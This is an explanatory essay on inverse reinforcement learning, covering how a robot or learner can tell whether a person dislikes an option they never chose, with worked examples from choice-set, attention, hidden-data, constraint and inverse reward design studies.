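A person with limited control over a robot is likely to have fewer options than the robot assumes. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, imagine somebody using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. An expert could keep the cup upright, but this person can't coordinate all the joints, and even their best attempt spills 75% of the coffee. If the robot assumes they could have spilled any amount, it concludes that they wanted to spill the coffee.

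Suppose the robot thinks the person could have spilled none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the coffee, each quarter is worth 1 point, and β is 1. After three such demonstrations, the robot is 99.8% sure that the person likes spilling coffee. If it knew that the only alternative was spilling the whole cup, it would be 95% sure that they wanted to keep the coffee in the cup.

Jonnavittula and Losey argue that robots should err towards underestimating the options a person had. They prove three results, assuming that the person always takes the best available option, that no two options have the same reward, and that the robot's list of options includes the one the person chose. Under these assumptions, each reward function is either consistent with the choice or ruled out by it.

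- A longer list can only rule out more reward functions, so a robot that overestimates the person's options becomes overconfident and one that underestimates them stays too cautious.
- In the worst case, overestimating leads the robot to rule out the true reward function and become certain of a wrong one.
- In the worst case, underestimating teaches the robot nothing, because the demonstration is the only option on its list and fits every reward function equally well.

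The robot can't wait for people to show it everything they can do, because people demonstrate what they want. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a person can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely, and β is 5, there is at most a 29% chance of seeing the cup turned over in 50 demonstrations. Their algorithm therefore generates alternatives from each demonstration. Some add small random errors to the movement, some use fewer joystick commands, and some hold the commands steady where the person changed them. The normaliser then includes only the demonstrations and these alternatives. Clumsier movements usually spill more, so the demonstration looks like an attempt to keep the cup upright.

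They tested it with ten students, who used a two-axis joystick to control an arm with seven joints. The tasks were to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle, stack a marker while the arm moved erratically, and carry coffee with controls that tilted the cup whenever the arm moved across the table. Each student gave three to five demonstrations per task. When the robot assumed the students could have demonstrated anything, it learned to copy their mistakes. The new method came closer to the true reward weights and produced nearly optimal movements, and the students rated it higher.

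The study shows that the method works when people can't demonstrate what they want. But the researchers designed all three tasks to be like this, so a robot that assumed people had too many options was bound to do badly. A harder test would be someone who could easily hold the cup upright but tilts it on purpose, because the algorithm never considers that they could have done better. A third robot, which compared the demonstrations only with randomly disturbed versions of them, also considered few alternatives but did worse than the full method, so the choice of alternatives matters as well as their number.

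### Should the assumed set be large or small?

Freedman and colleagues recommend the opposite policy of erring towards a large list, because it makes the relatively harmless class A2 more likely and B3 less likely. They also found that robots with too many options on their list were usually underconfident, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey prove that such robots are overconfident. Both measure confidence by the entropy of the robot's beliefs, relative to a robot that knows the real choice set, so different definitions don't explain the disagreement.

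Part of the explanation is that the proof assumes a robot that expects perfect choices. Take a robot with β = 1 that considers two equally likely reward weights, +1 and −1. An option's value is its reward if the weight is +1, and the reward changes sign if the weight is −1. The person chooses an option of value 1 over one of value −1. The table shows what happens if the robot wrongly adds a third option to its list.

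| Third option on the robot's list | Probability of weight +1 if β = 1 | Conclusion if the person never errs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | +1 |
| Value 0.9 | 0.82 | +1 |
| Value −2 | 0.96 | +1 |
| Value 2 | 0.69 | Neither weight fits |

The robot treats the third option as one that the person passed up, so it considers how likely somebody with each weight would have been to take it. A person with weight +1 would take the option of value 0.9 about 44% of the time, and a person with weight −1 only 12% of the time. Because the person didn't choose it, the robot becomes less confident that the weight is +1. The option of value −2 makes the robot more confident in +1, because it would mostly attract people with weight −1.

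So a list that is too long can make the robot either overconfident or underconfident, and so can a list that is too short. The table shows the second case if we treat its longer lists as the true ones. For example, if the person had the option of value 0.9 and the robot leaves it out, the robot's confidence rises from 0.82 to 0.88. Freedman and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in class A1.

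Even with perfect choices, the first proof shows only that a longer list leaves fewer possible reward functions, which doesn't always make the robot more certain. A robot might start out 98% sure of one reward function, with 1% on each of two others. If the longer list rules out the first, the robot is split evenly between the other two and is less certain than before. Having fewer candidates does mean greater certainty if all the reward functions start out equally likely.

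Jonnavittula and Losey also simulated people with several finite values of β, in tasks such as landing a spacecraft with slow reactions or steering three cars one at a time. The robot that assumed too many options was still overconfident, so perfect rationality isn't the whole explanation. One possible reason is that the simulated users made the same forced mistakes repeatedly, which could turn a mild error into near certainty, as with the coffee. The studies also differed in the extra options they included. Freedman and colleagues used only routes that are best for some reward function, while Jonnavittula and Losey's robot considered any demonstration. Neither study varied these factors separately, so the cause remains uncertain.

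The guarantee that underestimating people's options will at worst teach the robot nothing also depends on perfect rationality. Suppose a café offers soup, salad and cake. A customer values the soup at 1 point, the salad at 0.9 and the cake at −5, and always orders soup. The robot compares this true reward function with a rival on which soup is worth 1, salad −1 and cake 3. If its list of options includes cake, it will favour the true function, since the rival customer would usually have ordered cake. But if the list omits cake, ten orders of soup make the robot 99.4% sure of the rival. With β = 1, it expects somebody who likes soup and salad almost equally to switch between them, so it concludes that the customer must dislike salad. It may then bring her cake, because the rival function values cake most.

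The robot's safety therefore depends on which options are wrongly added or left out, not just on the length of the list. An extra option does most harm when the person would have preferred it but couldn't take it, as with the upright cup. Leaving out an option does most harm when the person turned it down and knowing this would have ruled out a wrong explanation, as with the cake. A long list makes most sense for people who can usually do what they want, and a short one for people who usually can't. Jonnavittula and Losey don't analyse lists that both add unavailable options and omit available ones, a group that includes the disastrous class B3. Their algorithm could produce such a list if some of its supposedly simpler movements were beyond the person's abilities. Its best protection against B3 is that those movements tend to be worse than the demonstration.

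### Near-duplicate options

Even when everything on the robot's list was available, the normaliser can be wrong because it counts similar options separately. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who can go left or right around an obstacle and finds both routes equally good. The Boltzmann rule gives each a probability of 50%. If the robot adds two slightly different versions of the right-hand route to its list, there are four equally good options and the probability of going left drops to 25%. But the person seems unlikely to go left half as often just because there are more ways of going right.

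They tested this with 80 people online, three of whom they excluded for failing an attention check. One group chose between a left and a right route, with a third, clearly worse route included to catch anyone who wasn't paying attention. In that group, 47.5% went left. Another group of 37 saw the same options plus two more right-hand routes, and 41% went left. The Boltzmann rule had predicted 23%. With a group this small, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points, so the result counts against the Boltzmann prediction but doesn't rule out that the extra routes had a real effect.

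The number of similar options also affects what a robot learns. Suppose a person is equally likely to dislike a carpet by 1 point or not to mind it. The routes are otherwise equal, β is 1, and the person takes a path that avoids the carpet.

| Routes on the robot's list | Probability of dislike after one walk | After ten walks |
|---|---|---|
| One path, one carpet route | 59% | 97.8% |
| One path, three similar carpet routes | 66% | 99.8% |
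| Three similar paths, one carpet route | 54% | 85% |

The person does the same thing in every row. Bobu and colleagues explain that a learner using the Boltzmann rule learns too much from a demonstration that resembles few other options, and too little from one that resembles many.

Their own rule, LESS, divides each option's weight by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(r(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′), summed over every option ξ′

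Here s(ξ, ξ′) measures how similar the features of two trajectories are. It is largest when they are identical and falls towards zero as they differ more. Three identical routes each get a third of the weight, so together they count as one. If the similar routes in the table were exact copies, LESS would give 59% after one walk and 97.8% after ten for all three lists.

LESS is the better choice only in some cases. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each rule, the robot learned most accurately when it used the same rule as the simulated person. Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a mug, and estimated the normaliser from samples of possible movements. When people had to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent answers than the Boltzmann rule from a single demonstration if the robot used up to 100 samples, but there was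 no difference with 300 or more. When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann rule was more consistent. The researchers couldn't tell whether it was also more accurate, since nobody knew the true reward functions.

Duplicates can also distort reward models for language, even though raters see both completions. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) defines a method as robust if adding near-copies of existing answers barely changes the reward function it learns. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the standard Bradley–Terry method isn't robust in this sense because it works much like a Borda count, a voting rule that scores candidates by how many others they beat on each ballot.

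Suppose raters with different tastes prefer email A to B 60% of the time, A to C 65% of the time, and B to C 80% of the time. If each pair comes up equally often, A wins 62.5% of its comparisons and B wins 60%, so A gets the higher reward. Now add an exact copy of C. A's win rate rises to 63.3% and B's to 66.7%, so B gets the higher reward, although nobody's opinion of either email has changed. If the two copies share the weight of one email, A leads again. "AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives" describes a weighted loss that is robust to near-copies, as long as raters' preferences change only gradually as the text changes.

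### Options that people overlook

The shopper could have reached the dull pack of peanuts, but it wasn't in her consideration set. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) point out in *Revealed Attention* that she may have bought the flashy pack only because she noticed nothing else, so an observer can't learn anything about her preferences without some assumption about her attention. *A Random Attention Model* (2017) makes the same point about people whose attention varies at random.

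Masatlioglu and colleagues therefore add the assumption that removing an option a person hasn't noticed doesn't change which others they notice. Suppose a shopper buys x when y is also on the shelf, but buys something else once y is gone. She must have noticed y, or its removal wouldn't have changed her choice, so she preferred x to y. This inference requires seeing what she chooses both with and without y.

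One example is a supermarket with two aisles and a customer who visits only the first. Ill-fitting boxes and stocking rules determine what she sees there.

 The first aisle holds two products, and she likes almonds best, then cashews, walnuts and peanuts.

| Products in stock | What she sees in the first aisle | What she buys |
|---|---|---|
| All four | Peanuts and walnuts | Walnuts |
| All except peanuts | Walnuts and cashews | Cashews |
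| Cashews and almonds | Cashews and almonds | Almonds |

Removing the peanuts changes her choice, so she prefers walnuts to peanuts. Removing the walnuts as well changes it again, so she prefers cashews to walnuts, and therefore to peanuts. That conclusion is correct, even though she never buys cashews while the shop has peanuts. A learner that assumed she saw every option would conclude that she prefers peanuts to cashews.

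The method depends on changes of this kind. Masatlioglu and colleagues note that if a person's choices are perfectly consistent, an observer can't tell whether the person considered every option or only the ones they chose. So consistent behaviour isn't evidence that a learner has the right choice set.

An observer can learn more from how often people choose each option. *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2012) models a person who notices each option a with a fixed probability γ(a), independently of the others, and chooses the best one they notice. If they notice none, they choose nothing. The probability of choosing a is therefore γ(a) multiplied by 1 − γ(b) for every better option b.

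Suppose shoppers notice the flashy pack 90% of the time and the dull one 30% of the time, and prefer the dull one. They buy the dull pack on 30% of visits, the flashy one on 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%, and nothing on 7%. A learner using the Boltzmann rule would conclude that the flashy pack is worth 0.74 points more. But removing the dull pack from the shop raises sales of the flashy one to 90% of visits, while removing the flashy pack leaves sales of the dull one at 30%. In this model, an option can only take sales from one that shoppers like less, so they must prefer the dull pack.

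With at least three options, the observer can also work out how often people notice each one from how often they leave with nothing:

γ(a) = 1 − √(N(a, b) × N(a, c) / N(b, c))

where N(a, b) is the probability of leaving with nothing when only a and b are on sale. If a third pack has a 50% chance of being noticed, the values for the flashy pack are N(a, b) = 0.07, N(a, c) = 0.05 and N(b, c) = 0.35, which give the correct 90%.

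These results depend on attention to an option staying the same regardless of which other options are available. Manzini and Mariotti prove that if attention can vary freely with the other options, any preference ordering can explain any pattern of choices in which every option has some chance of being chosen. They cite evidence that such effects are weak for consumer brands, but a learner can't assume the same for people controlling a robot or writing an email.

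Their model also complicates the correction for duplicates. Suppose a person prefers buses to trains and notices each vehicle half the time. With one bus and one train, they take the train 25% of the time. A second bus that differs only in colour gives them another chance to notice a bus, so they take the train only 12.5% of the time. LESS would treat the two buses as one and predict no change. Whether near-copies should count separately therefore depends on whether they make people more likely to notice that kind of option.

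Sometimes no reward function can make up for a wrong assumption about attention. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applied ordinary IRL to 100 trips by a simulated driver with limited attention. The driver had crossed two patches of ice about equally often. The policy IRL produced crossed the first patch but largely avoided the second, and it sometimes failed to reach the goal.

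People can also overlook a feature of what they are doing rather than a whole option. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own β, which is low if the person paid little attention to that feature. Demonstrations alone can't show whether the person didn't care about a feature or wasn't paying attention to it, so the robot explains which features are unclear and asks for more demonstrations.

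## How can dislike be told apart from other reasons for an absence?

Suppose the robot has the right list of options and the person has noticed all of them, but she still never crosses the carpet. She may dislike carpets, but it may also be that the camera misses some of her walks, that she wrongly believes the carpet is wet, or that her landlord has told her to keep off it. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on IRL with a wrong model of the person, warn that a learner can predict people's actions well and still be wrong about their values. Each of the explanations other than dislike leads to a different mistake and needs a different test.

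### Acts that nobody recorded

Suppose someone walks behind a hedge, where she can either cross a lawn or follow a path, and comes out at the far end. The learner assigns a probability of 0.5 to her crossing the lawn. If it records no crossing because it couldn't see her route, the gradient for the lawn is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the hedge alone leads the learner to infer that she dislikes lawns.

*Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data* (Bogert, Lin and colleagues, 2016) describes the simple precaution of leaving hidden stretches of behavior out of the calculation. The gradient is then zero for any feature that occurs only in those stretches, so the learner never finds a weight for it.

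Their own method estimates what happened in the gaps. Suppose the learner initially gives each route a 50% chance, and the person comes out within 30 seconds, as people do on 90% of walks across the lawn and 20% of walks along the path. The probability that she crossed the lawn is then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%, so the gradient is 0.82 − 0.5 = +0.32, and the weight of the lawn goes up. The learner refits the weights to the completed records, then re-estimates the gaps with the new weights, and repeats both steps until the weights settle. The method still needs some observable evidence of which route the person took. If the timing were the same for both routes, the estimate would stay at 50% and the gradient would be zero.

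To test this on people, Bogert and colleagues recorded volunteers sorting 24 balls into two bins by colour. Half the balls were soft clay, which a firm grip would deform. The cameras couldn't measure force, but gentle movements took longer on average. A robot arm then sorted the balls using a reward function learned from one run. When the learner left out the hidden grip, the arm damaged 11 balls. An earlier method that also ignored hidden data damaged five. The new method damaged none, and neither did a learner that had been given the type of grip. The experiment covered a single task with very little data, but the new method also did well in a simulation where a drone tracked a fugitive through partly forested land.

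One can test whether faulty recording explains an absence by comparing places the camera covers well with places it covers badly. If the person seems to avoid lawns only in the badly covered places, the problem is in the recording.

### Information that the record lacks

A record can include everything people did and still leave out their reasons. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine doctors who give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to the rest. If the dataset doesn't include blood pressure, the result of ordinary IRL is that B is better for every patient and doctors make a mistake 25% of the time. With β = 1, the inferred reward for B is log 3, or about 1.1 points, higher than for A. A system that acted on this would give B to everyone, including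 those who need A.

Benac and colleagues can't recover the missing information, but they estimate how much of it there may be. They first run ordinary IRL on the record and freeze the resulting reward function r. They then give each trajectory n its own adjustment, which changes the reward for action a in recorded state x to

r(x, a) + Σ κ(x, μₖ) × z(n, k, a), summed over a set of reference points μₖ

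Here κ is 1 at the reference point and falls towards zero with distance from it. The z values are the adjustments, and a penalty keeps them as small as possible, so they should grow only where the record doesn't explain what someone did. Their average total size for a trajectory measures how much information may be missing.

The researchers tried this on simulated walkers with hidden reasons for turning left or right, on a simulator of monthly chemotherapy decisions, and on real intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure.

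| Data | What the learner could see | Actions matched by ordinary IRL | Actions matched with adjustments | Average size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkers, one turn | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Walkers, two turns with the same hidden reason | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Walkers, two turns with separate hidden reasons | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Chemotherapy | All but one feature | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
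| Chemotherapy | Time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Chemotherapy | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

For the walkers, the percentages cover only the areas where the hidden reasons matter. The better match is weak evidence by itself, since large enough adjustments could reproduce any sequence of actions. The sizes of the adjustments are more informative, because they grow as the researchers hide more useful information, and in the intensive-care data they hardly change when the learner gains features that predict little.

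The method assumes that the experts acted almost optimally, so it also counts their real mistakes as missing information. The adjustments can show where the record fails to explain a decision, but not why. For the two treatments, researchers could test the explanation by recording blood pressure and checking whether A is still missing among patients with low readings.

The learner may also have information that the person doesn't. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes she knew it was closed will infer that she wanted a walk rather than a drink.

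### Misjudged consequences

People can also be wrong about what their actions will do. Suppose a wooden bridge would save a woman 2 points of effort, but she thinks there is a 30% chance that it will collapse and she will lose 10 points. To her, crossing is worth 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1, so with β = 1 she crosses 27% of the time. If the robot has correct information that the bridge is sound and assumes she has it too, it can explain her behaviour only by giving bridges a weight of −3. It will then avoid bridges everywhere on her behalf, although she dislikes only falling in, not bridges themselves.

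Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, try to learn people's beliefs before their preferences. The learner first observes somebody doing tasks with a known reward and attributes systematic mistakes to wrong beliefs about how actions work. It then uses these beliefs in place of the real transition probabilities when it infers the reward for a new task. A single known task isn't enough, because anything the person did would be consistent with a belief that every action leads straight to the goal.

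In a simulated grid, a user had mixed up the direction keys. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) failed to learn accurate rewards from the user's behaviour, but it succeeded when given estimates of the user's beliefs about the keys from other tasks. Estimating beliefs and rewards together worked better than chance but much worse than IRL with those earlier estimates.

Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play a game in which they landed a spacecraft. The players acted as if gravity were weaker than it was, and the learner inferred that they expected a slower game. When a program converted their commands into ones that would have the effects they seemed to expect, they landed successfully much more often. This supports the idea that people misjudge consequences in systematic ways. But the study tested assistance with a known goal, so the evidence that the method improves reward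 inference comes only from the simulation.

In the bridge example, the robot could tell the woman that the bridge is sound. If she starts crossing it, she was worried about falling in. If she still goes round, dislike becomes more likely.

Someone may also put off a task they care about even though they understand the consequences. Steinhardt and Evans simulate Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and waits until the last day. After six days, a learner that assumes she is rational apart from random noise gives a very high probability that the finished paper is worth less to her than the effort. Once she writes it, the learner attributes her behavior to noise and returns to roughly its original estimate. A second learner, which allows for the possibility that she gives too much weight to immediate costs, never gives a high probability that she doesn't care.

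### Rules, prices and habits

A rule can keep people away from something they would enjoy. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a model of what people would do without the rule, then rank possible rules by how much more probable each makes the observed behaviour. If the forbidden routes had total probability p, ruling them out multiplies the probability of every remaining route by 1/(1 − p). In the earlier garden with ten routes, four cross the lawn and one passes the pond. A rule against crossing the lawn makes 20 trips along the paved path about 27,000 times as probable, while a rule against passing the pond makes them about eight times as probable.

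*How To Not Drive* (2021) takes a similar approach to traffic and looks for the combination of state and action that its model produces most often and experts never do. According to *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024), an earlier method assumes that any route with a higher reward than the demonstrated one must be forbidden, since the expert would otherwise have taken it. This method also makes the closed-world assumption, but it infers a rule from the absence rather than a dislike.

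None of this distinguishes a rule from a dislike. When nobody crosses the grass, the best-fitting weight for grass is minus infinity, and a dislike that strong gives each observed trip the same probability as a rule against crossing would. But the distinction matters in other settings. If a student keeps off the college lawn only because of a rule, a robot that infers dislike will needlessly avoid the grass in her own garden. If she does dislike grass, a robot that infers a rule may refuse to cross a lawn in an emergency, even though she would gladly cross it.

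Other people's behaviour can help to distinguish dislike from other reasons. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) studies demonstrators who want different things but follow the same constraints, such as drivers with different destinations who all keep a safe distance. If half of all students dislike grass and their tastes are independent, the chance that ten students all dislike it is about 1 in 1,000, so a lawn that all ten avoid is probably off limits. This test fails for things nearly everyone dislikes, such as lava.

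Another test is to make the alternative worse. Suppose the alternative to the lawn becomes a detour that loses the person 6 points. With β = 1, someone who dislikes grass by 3 points will now cross it 95% of the time, while someone following a strict rule never will. If the person still takes the detour, that multiplies the odds of a rule by about 21, though a stronger dislike would also explain it. Many rules aren't strict, either. In the grid of *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), breaking a constraint loses 50 points and an ordinary step loses 4, so breaking the rule loses fewer points than obeying it if obeying takes at least 13 extra steps.

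Prices cause a similar confusion. A customer who never orders oysters may love them but be unwilling to pay £30. If the learner's features don't include price, it has to treat the absence as dislike of oysters, so it won't offer her any at a free buffet. Watching what she orders at different prices, or when somebody else is paying, would show whether she dislikes the oysters or just the price.

Habit makes an absence look like better evidence than it is, because the learner counts every repetition as a fresh decision. In the earlier example, ten walks along a path raised the probability that the person disliked the carpet to 97.8%. If there is instead a 90% chance each day after the first that they repeat the previous day's route without thinking, then on average fewer than two of the ten walks were real choices, and the probability of dislike is only 56%. If roadworks close the path for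 a week, the person has a reason to think about the route again, and the learner can see whether they go back to the path afterwards.

### When the person is teaching

A robot can learn more from what a person doesn't do if the person knows it is learning from them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a person who can reach a goal over pavement or grass, and a robot that needs to know whether grass is allowed. If grass is allowed, a person who is just trying to reach the goal takes each route half the time, while a person who is teaching always walks on the grass to show that it is fine. If the robot starts out 50% sure that grass is forbidden and then sees the person take the pavement, it should become 67% sure if the person was just trying to reach the goal, and completely sure if they were teaching.

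A robot that wrongly assumes it is being taught will therefore read far too much into an absence. Milli and Dragan call a person who just does the task literal and one who tries to inform the robot pedagogic. They use the same words for robots, depending on which kind of person the robot expects. They prove that a literal robot with a pedagogic person always does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person, for three reasons:

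- A pedagogic person adapts to a literal robot, so the two do at least as well together as a literal person and a literal robot.
- The literal robot is by definition the best response to a literal person.
- A pedagogic robot therefore can't do better with a literal person than a literal robot does, and the literal robot does at least as well again when the person teaches.

The proof requires that the robot responds optimally to the person it expects and that the person's attempts to teach don't make things worse. Milli and Dragan checked the result using data from 60 people who had moved through grids with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points. In one condition, participants were asked only to earn points, while in the other they were also told that someone else would learn from their route and that they would share in that person's score.

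As expected, the pedagogic robot did badly with people who weren't teaching. But it also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason may be that people vary, since the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of those asked to teach. In simulations with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, but it still beat the literal robot, so variation explains only part of the result.

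The teachers were more likely to visit several safe colours and to walk in loops over safe tiles, which earned them nothing directly. Such detours may help a robot recognise teaching. Without them, the robot has little reason to assume that the person meant anything by leaving an option out.

Choosing the model that best predicts behaviour doesn't solve the problem. In an example from Milli and Dragan, one model of a person gives the observed behaviour four times the probability that another does. Yet when the learner uses Bayes' rule to infer the person's preferences, the better predictor gives the correct answers a lower joint probability, 12.5% against 14.8%. Steinhardt and Evans describe a more everyday case in which someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys boring work predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time.

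### Bad or unknown?

A learner that can't rule out the other explanations has to decide how to treat an option that nobody took. Soft Q imitation learning gives the lowest reward to every move that wasn't demonstrated. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead keeps the reward uncertain when the absence carries no information.

They study a person who writes a reward function, though the same reasoning applies to demonstrations. Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefers dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that works well where she tests it, but there is no lava there and she doesn't think to mention any. A robot that takes her function literally has no reason to avoid lava. Inverse reward design treats the function as evidence of what she wants, on the assumption that she probably chose it because it led to good behaviour in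 the training environment. If w* is the true list of weights and w̃ is the one she wrote,

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × w*·φ̃)

where φ̃ stands for the average feature counts that w̃ produces in training and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. The normaliser sums over all the other functions she could have written. Since there was no lava, the lava count in φ̃ is zero for every one of them, and the true weight of lava drops out of both the numerator and the normaliser. If the robot's prior treats the weights as independent, its belief about lava stays exactly where it started. Its belief about grass does change, because there was grass for the robot to avoid.

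Computing that normaliser requires solving a planning problem for every function Alice might have written. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' approximations, the robot works out how it would behave in training under the function she did write, then runs maximum-entropy IRL as though it had seen β demonstrations of that behaviour. The value of β is higher when Alice is assumed to be better at writing reward functions.

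Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. If good and bad values are equally plausible, the average is zero, and a robot that plans with the average will take the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the uncertainty with risk-averse planning, which avoids options that might turn out very badly. They report that in simulated grids this combination did much better than following the written reward literally, even when the robot had raw sensor readings instead of a lava detector.

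A robot that treats unvisited ground as bad and one that treats it as unknown may both stay off it, but for different reasons. Suppose a shortcut across the ground saves 2 points, but crossing loses 5 points only if the person dislikes it. Both robots plan for the worst possibility that has at least a 5% probability.

| | Treats the ground as bad | Treats the ground as unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Initial probability that the person dislikes it | 99% | 50% |
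| Action now | Goes round | Goes round |
| Most that a reliable answer from the person is worth | 0.02 points | 1 point |
| Probability of dislike after seeing the person cross once, with an equally good path available | 57% | 1.3% |
| Action after that | Goes round | Takes the shortcut |

If asking takes half a point's worth of the person's time, only the robot that treats the ground as unknown will ask. One crossing is also enough to change that robot's behaviour (with β = 1), while the other robot still rates dislike as more likely than not.

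Caution has drawbacks too. If every route crosses something unfamiliar, a robot that plans for the worst may do nothing. And if it never asks and never sees anyone cross, it will always go around unfamiliar ground, just as it would if it had concluded that the ground was bad.

### Four checks before inferring dislike

The carpet example shows how easily a different assumption can undermine a confident conclusion. The table below keeps the ten walks and the three equally likely hypotheses from earlier, and changes one assumption at a time.

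| Assumption | Probability of dislike after ten walks |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions, with β = 1 | 97.8% |
| β = 0.5 | 89% |
| β = 0.1 | 50% |
| No carpet route was available | 33% |
| 1% chance that the person didn't know of the carpet route | 72% |
| 10% chance that the person didn't know of it | 41% |

Before looking at any preferences, it makes sense for the learner to do the easiest check, which is to count the occasions for taking the option and estimate how often an indifferent person would have taken it. If the occasions are independent, that estimate must be about three before an absence can cut the odds of indifference to a twentieth of what they were. The robot that walked through the far-away vase shows why the learner should conclude "unknown" rather than "doesn't mind" when the estimate is low.

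If there were enough occasions, the next step is to vary the assumed choice set and β. A conclusion that disappears when β changes from 1 to 0.1 depends on the assumption about how consistently people choose. Freedman and colleagues' grid experiments show that assuming the wrong choice set can even reverse the conclusion. The form of the model matters as well as its settings, as Alice's unfinished paper showed. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that the relationship between what people want and what they do is much more complex than any standard model, including the Boltzmann rule.

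The learner should then add a term for unawareness, even if it seems unlikely, because a 1% chance of it lowers the probability of dislike to 72%. The calculation is the same for any other reason that would have kept the person on the path whatever they thought of carpets, such as a strict rule or a firm belief that the carpet was wet. One term can therefore protect against several mistakes, but it can't show which explanation is true.

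Asking comes last because it takes up the person's time, but it can settle questions that further watching can't. Suppose the learner allows a 10% chance of unawareness and so estimates a 41% probability of dislike. If the person says they dislike the carpet, and such answers are right 90% of the time, that probability rises to 86%.

To find out whether someone dislikes an absent option, we have to ask about that option. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is choosing a reward function for a program that books flights. She would pay $3 to avoid flying overnight, but she forgets to include this because the best flight in her test set is a $7 daytime one. Her choice shows that she prefers this flight to the others in the set, but not how she feels about overnight flights. The method therefore has her choose between two reward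 functions, one that would book a $6 overnight flight and one that would book an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, which shows that avoiding the overnight flight is worth more to her than the $2 difference.

In simulations with 20 features, asking as few as five small questions, even randomly chosen ones, led to better decisions in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing the most informative questions worked better still. But the simulated designers answered according to the same model of choice that the learner assumed, so the results don't show how well real people would answer. The learner has to ask for the reason as well as the preference. Someone who hates carpets and someone whose landlord has forbidden walking on the carpet would both answer yes to "Should I keep off the carpet?", but their answers to "Would you cross it if your landlord didn't mind?"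 would differ.
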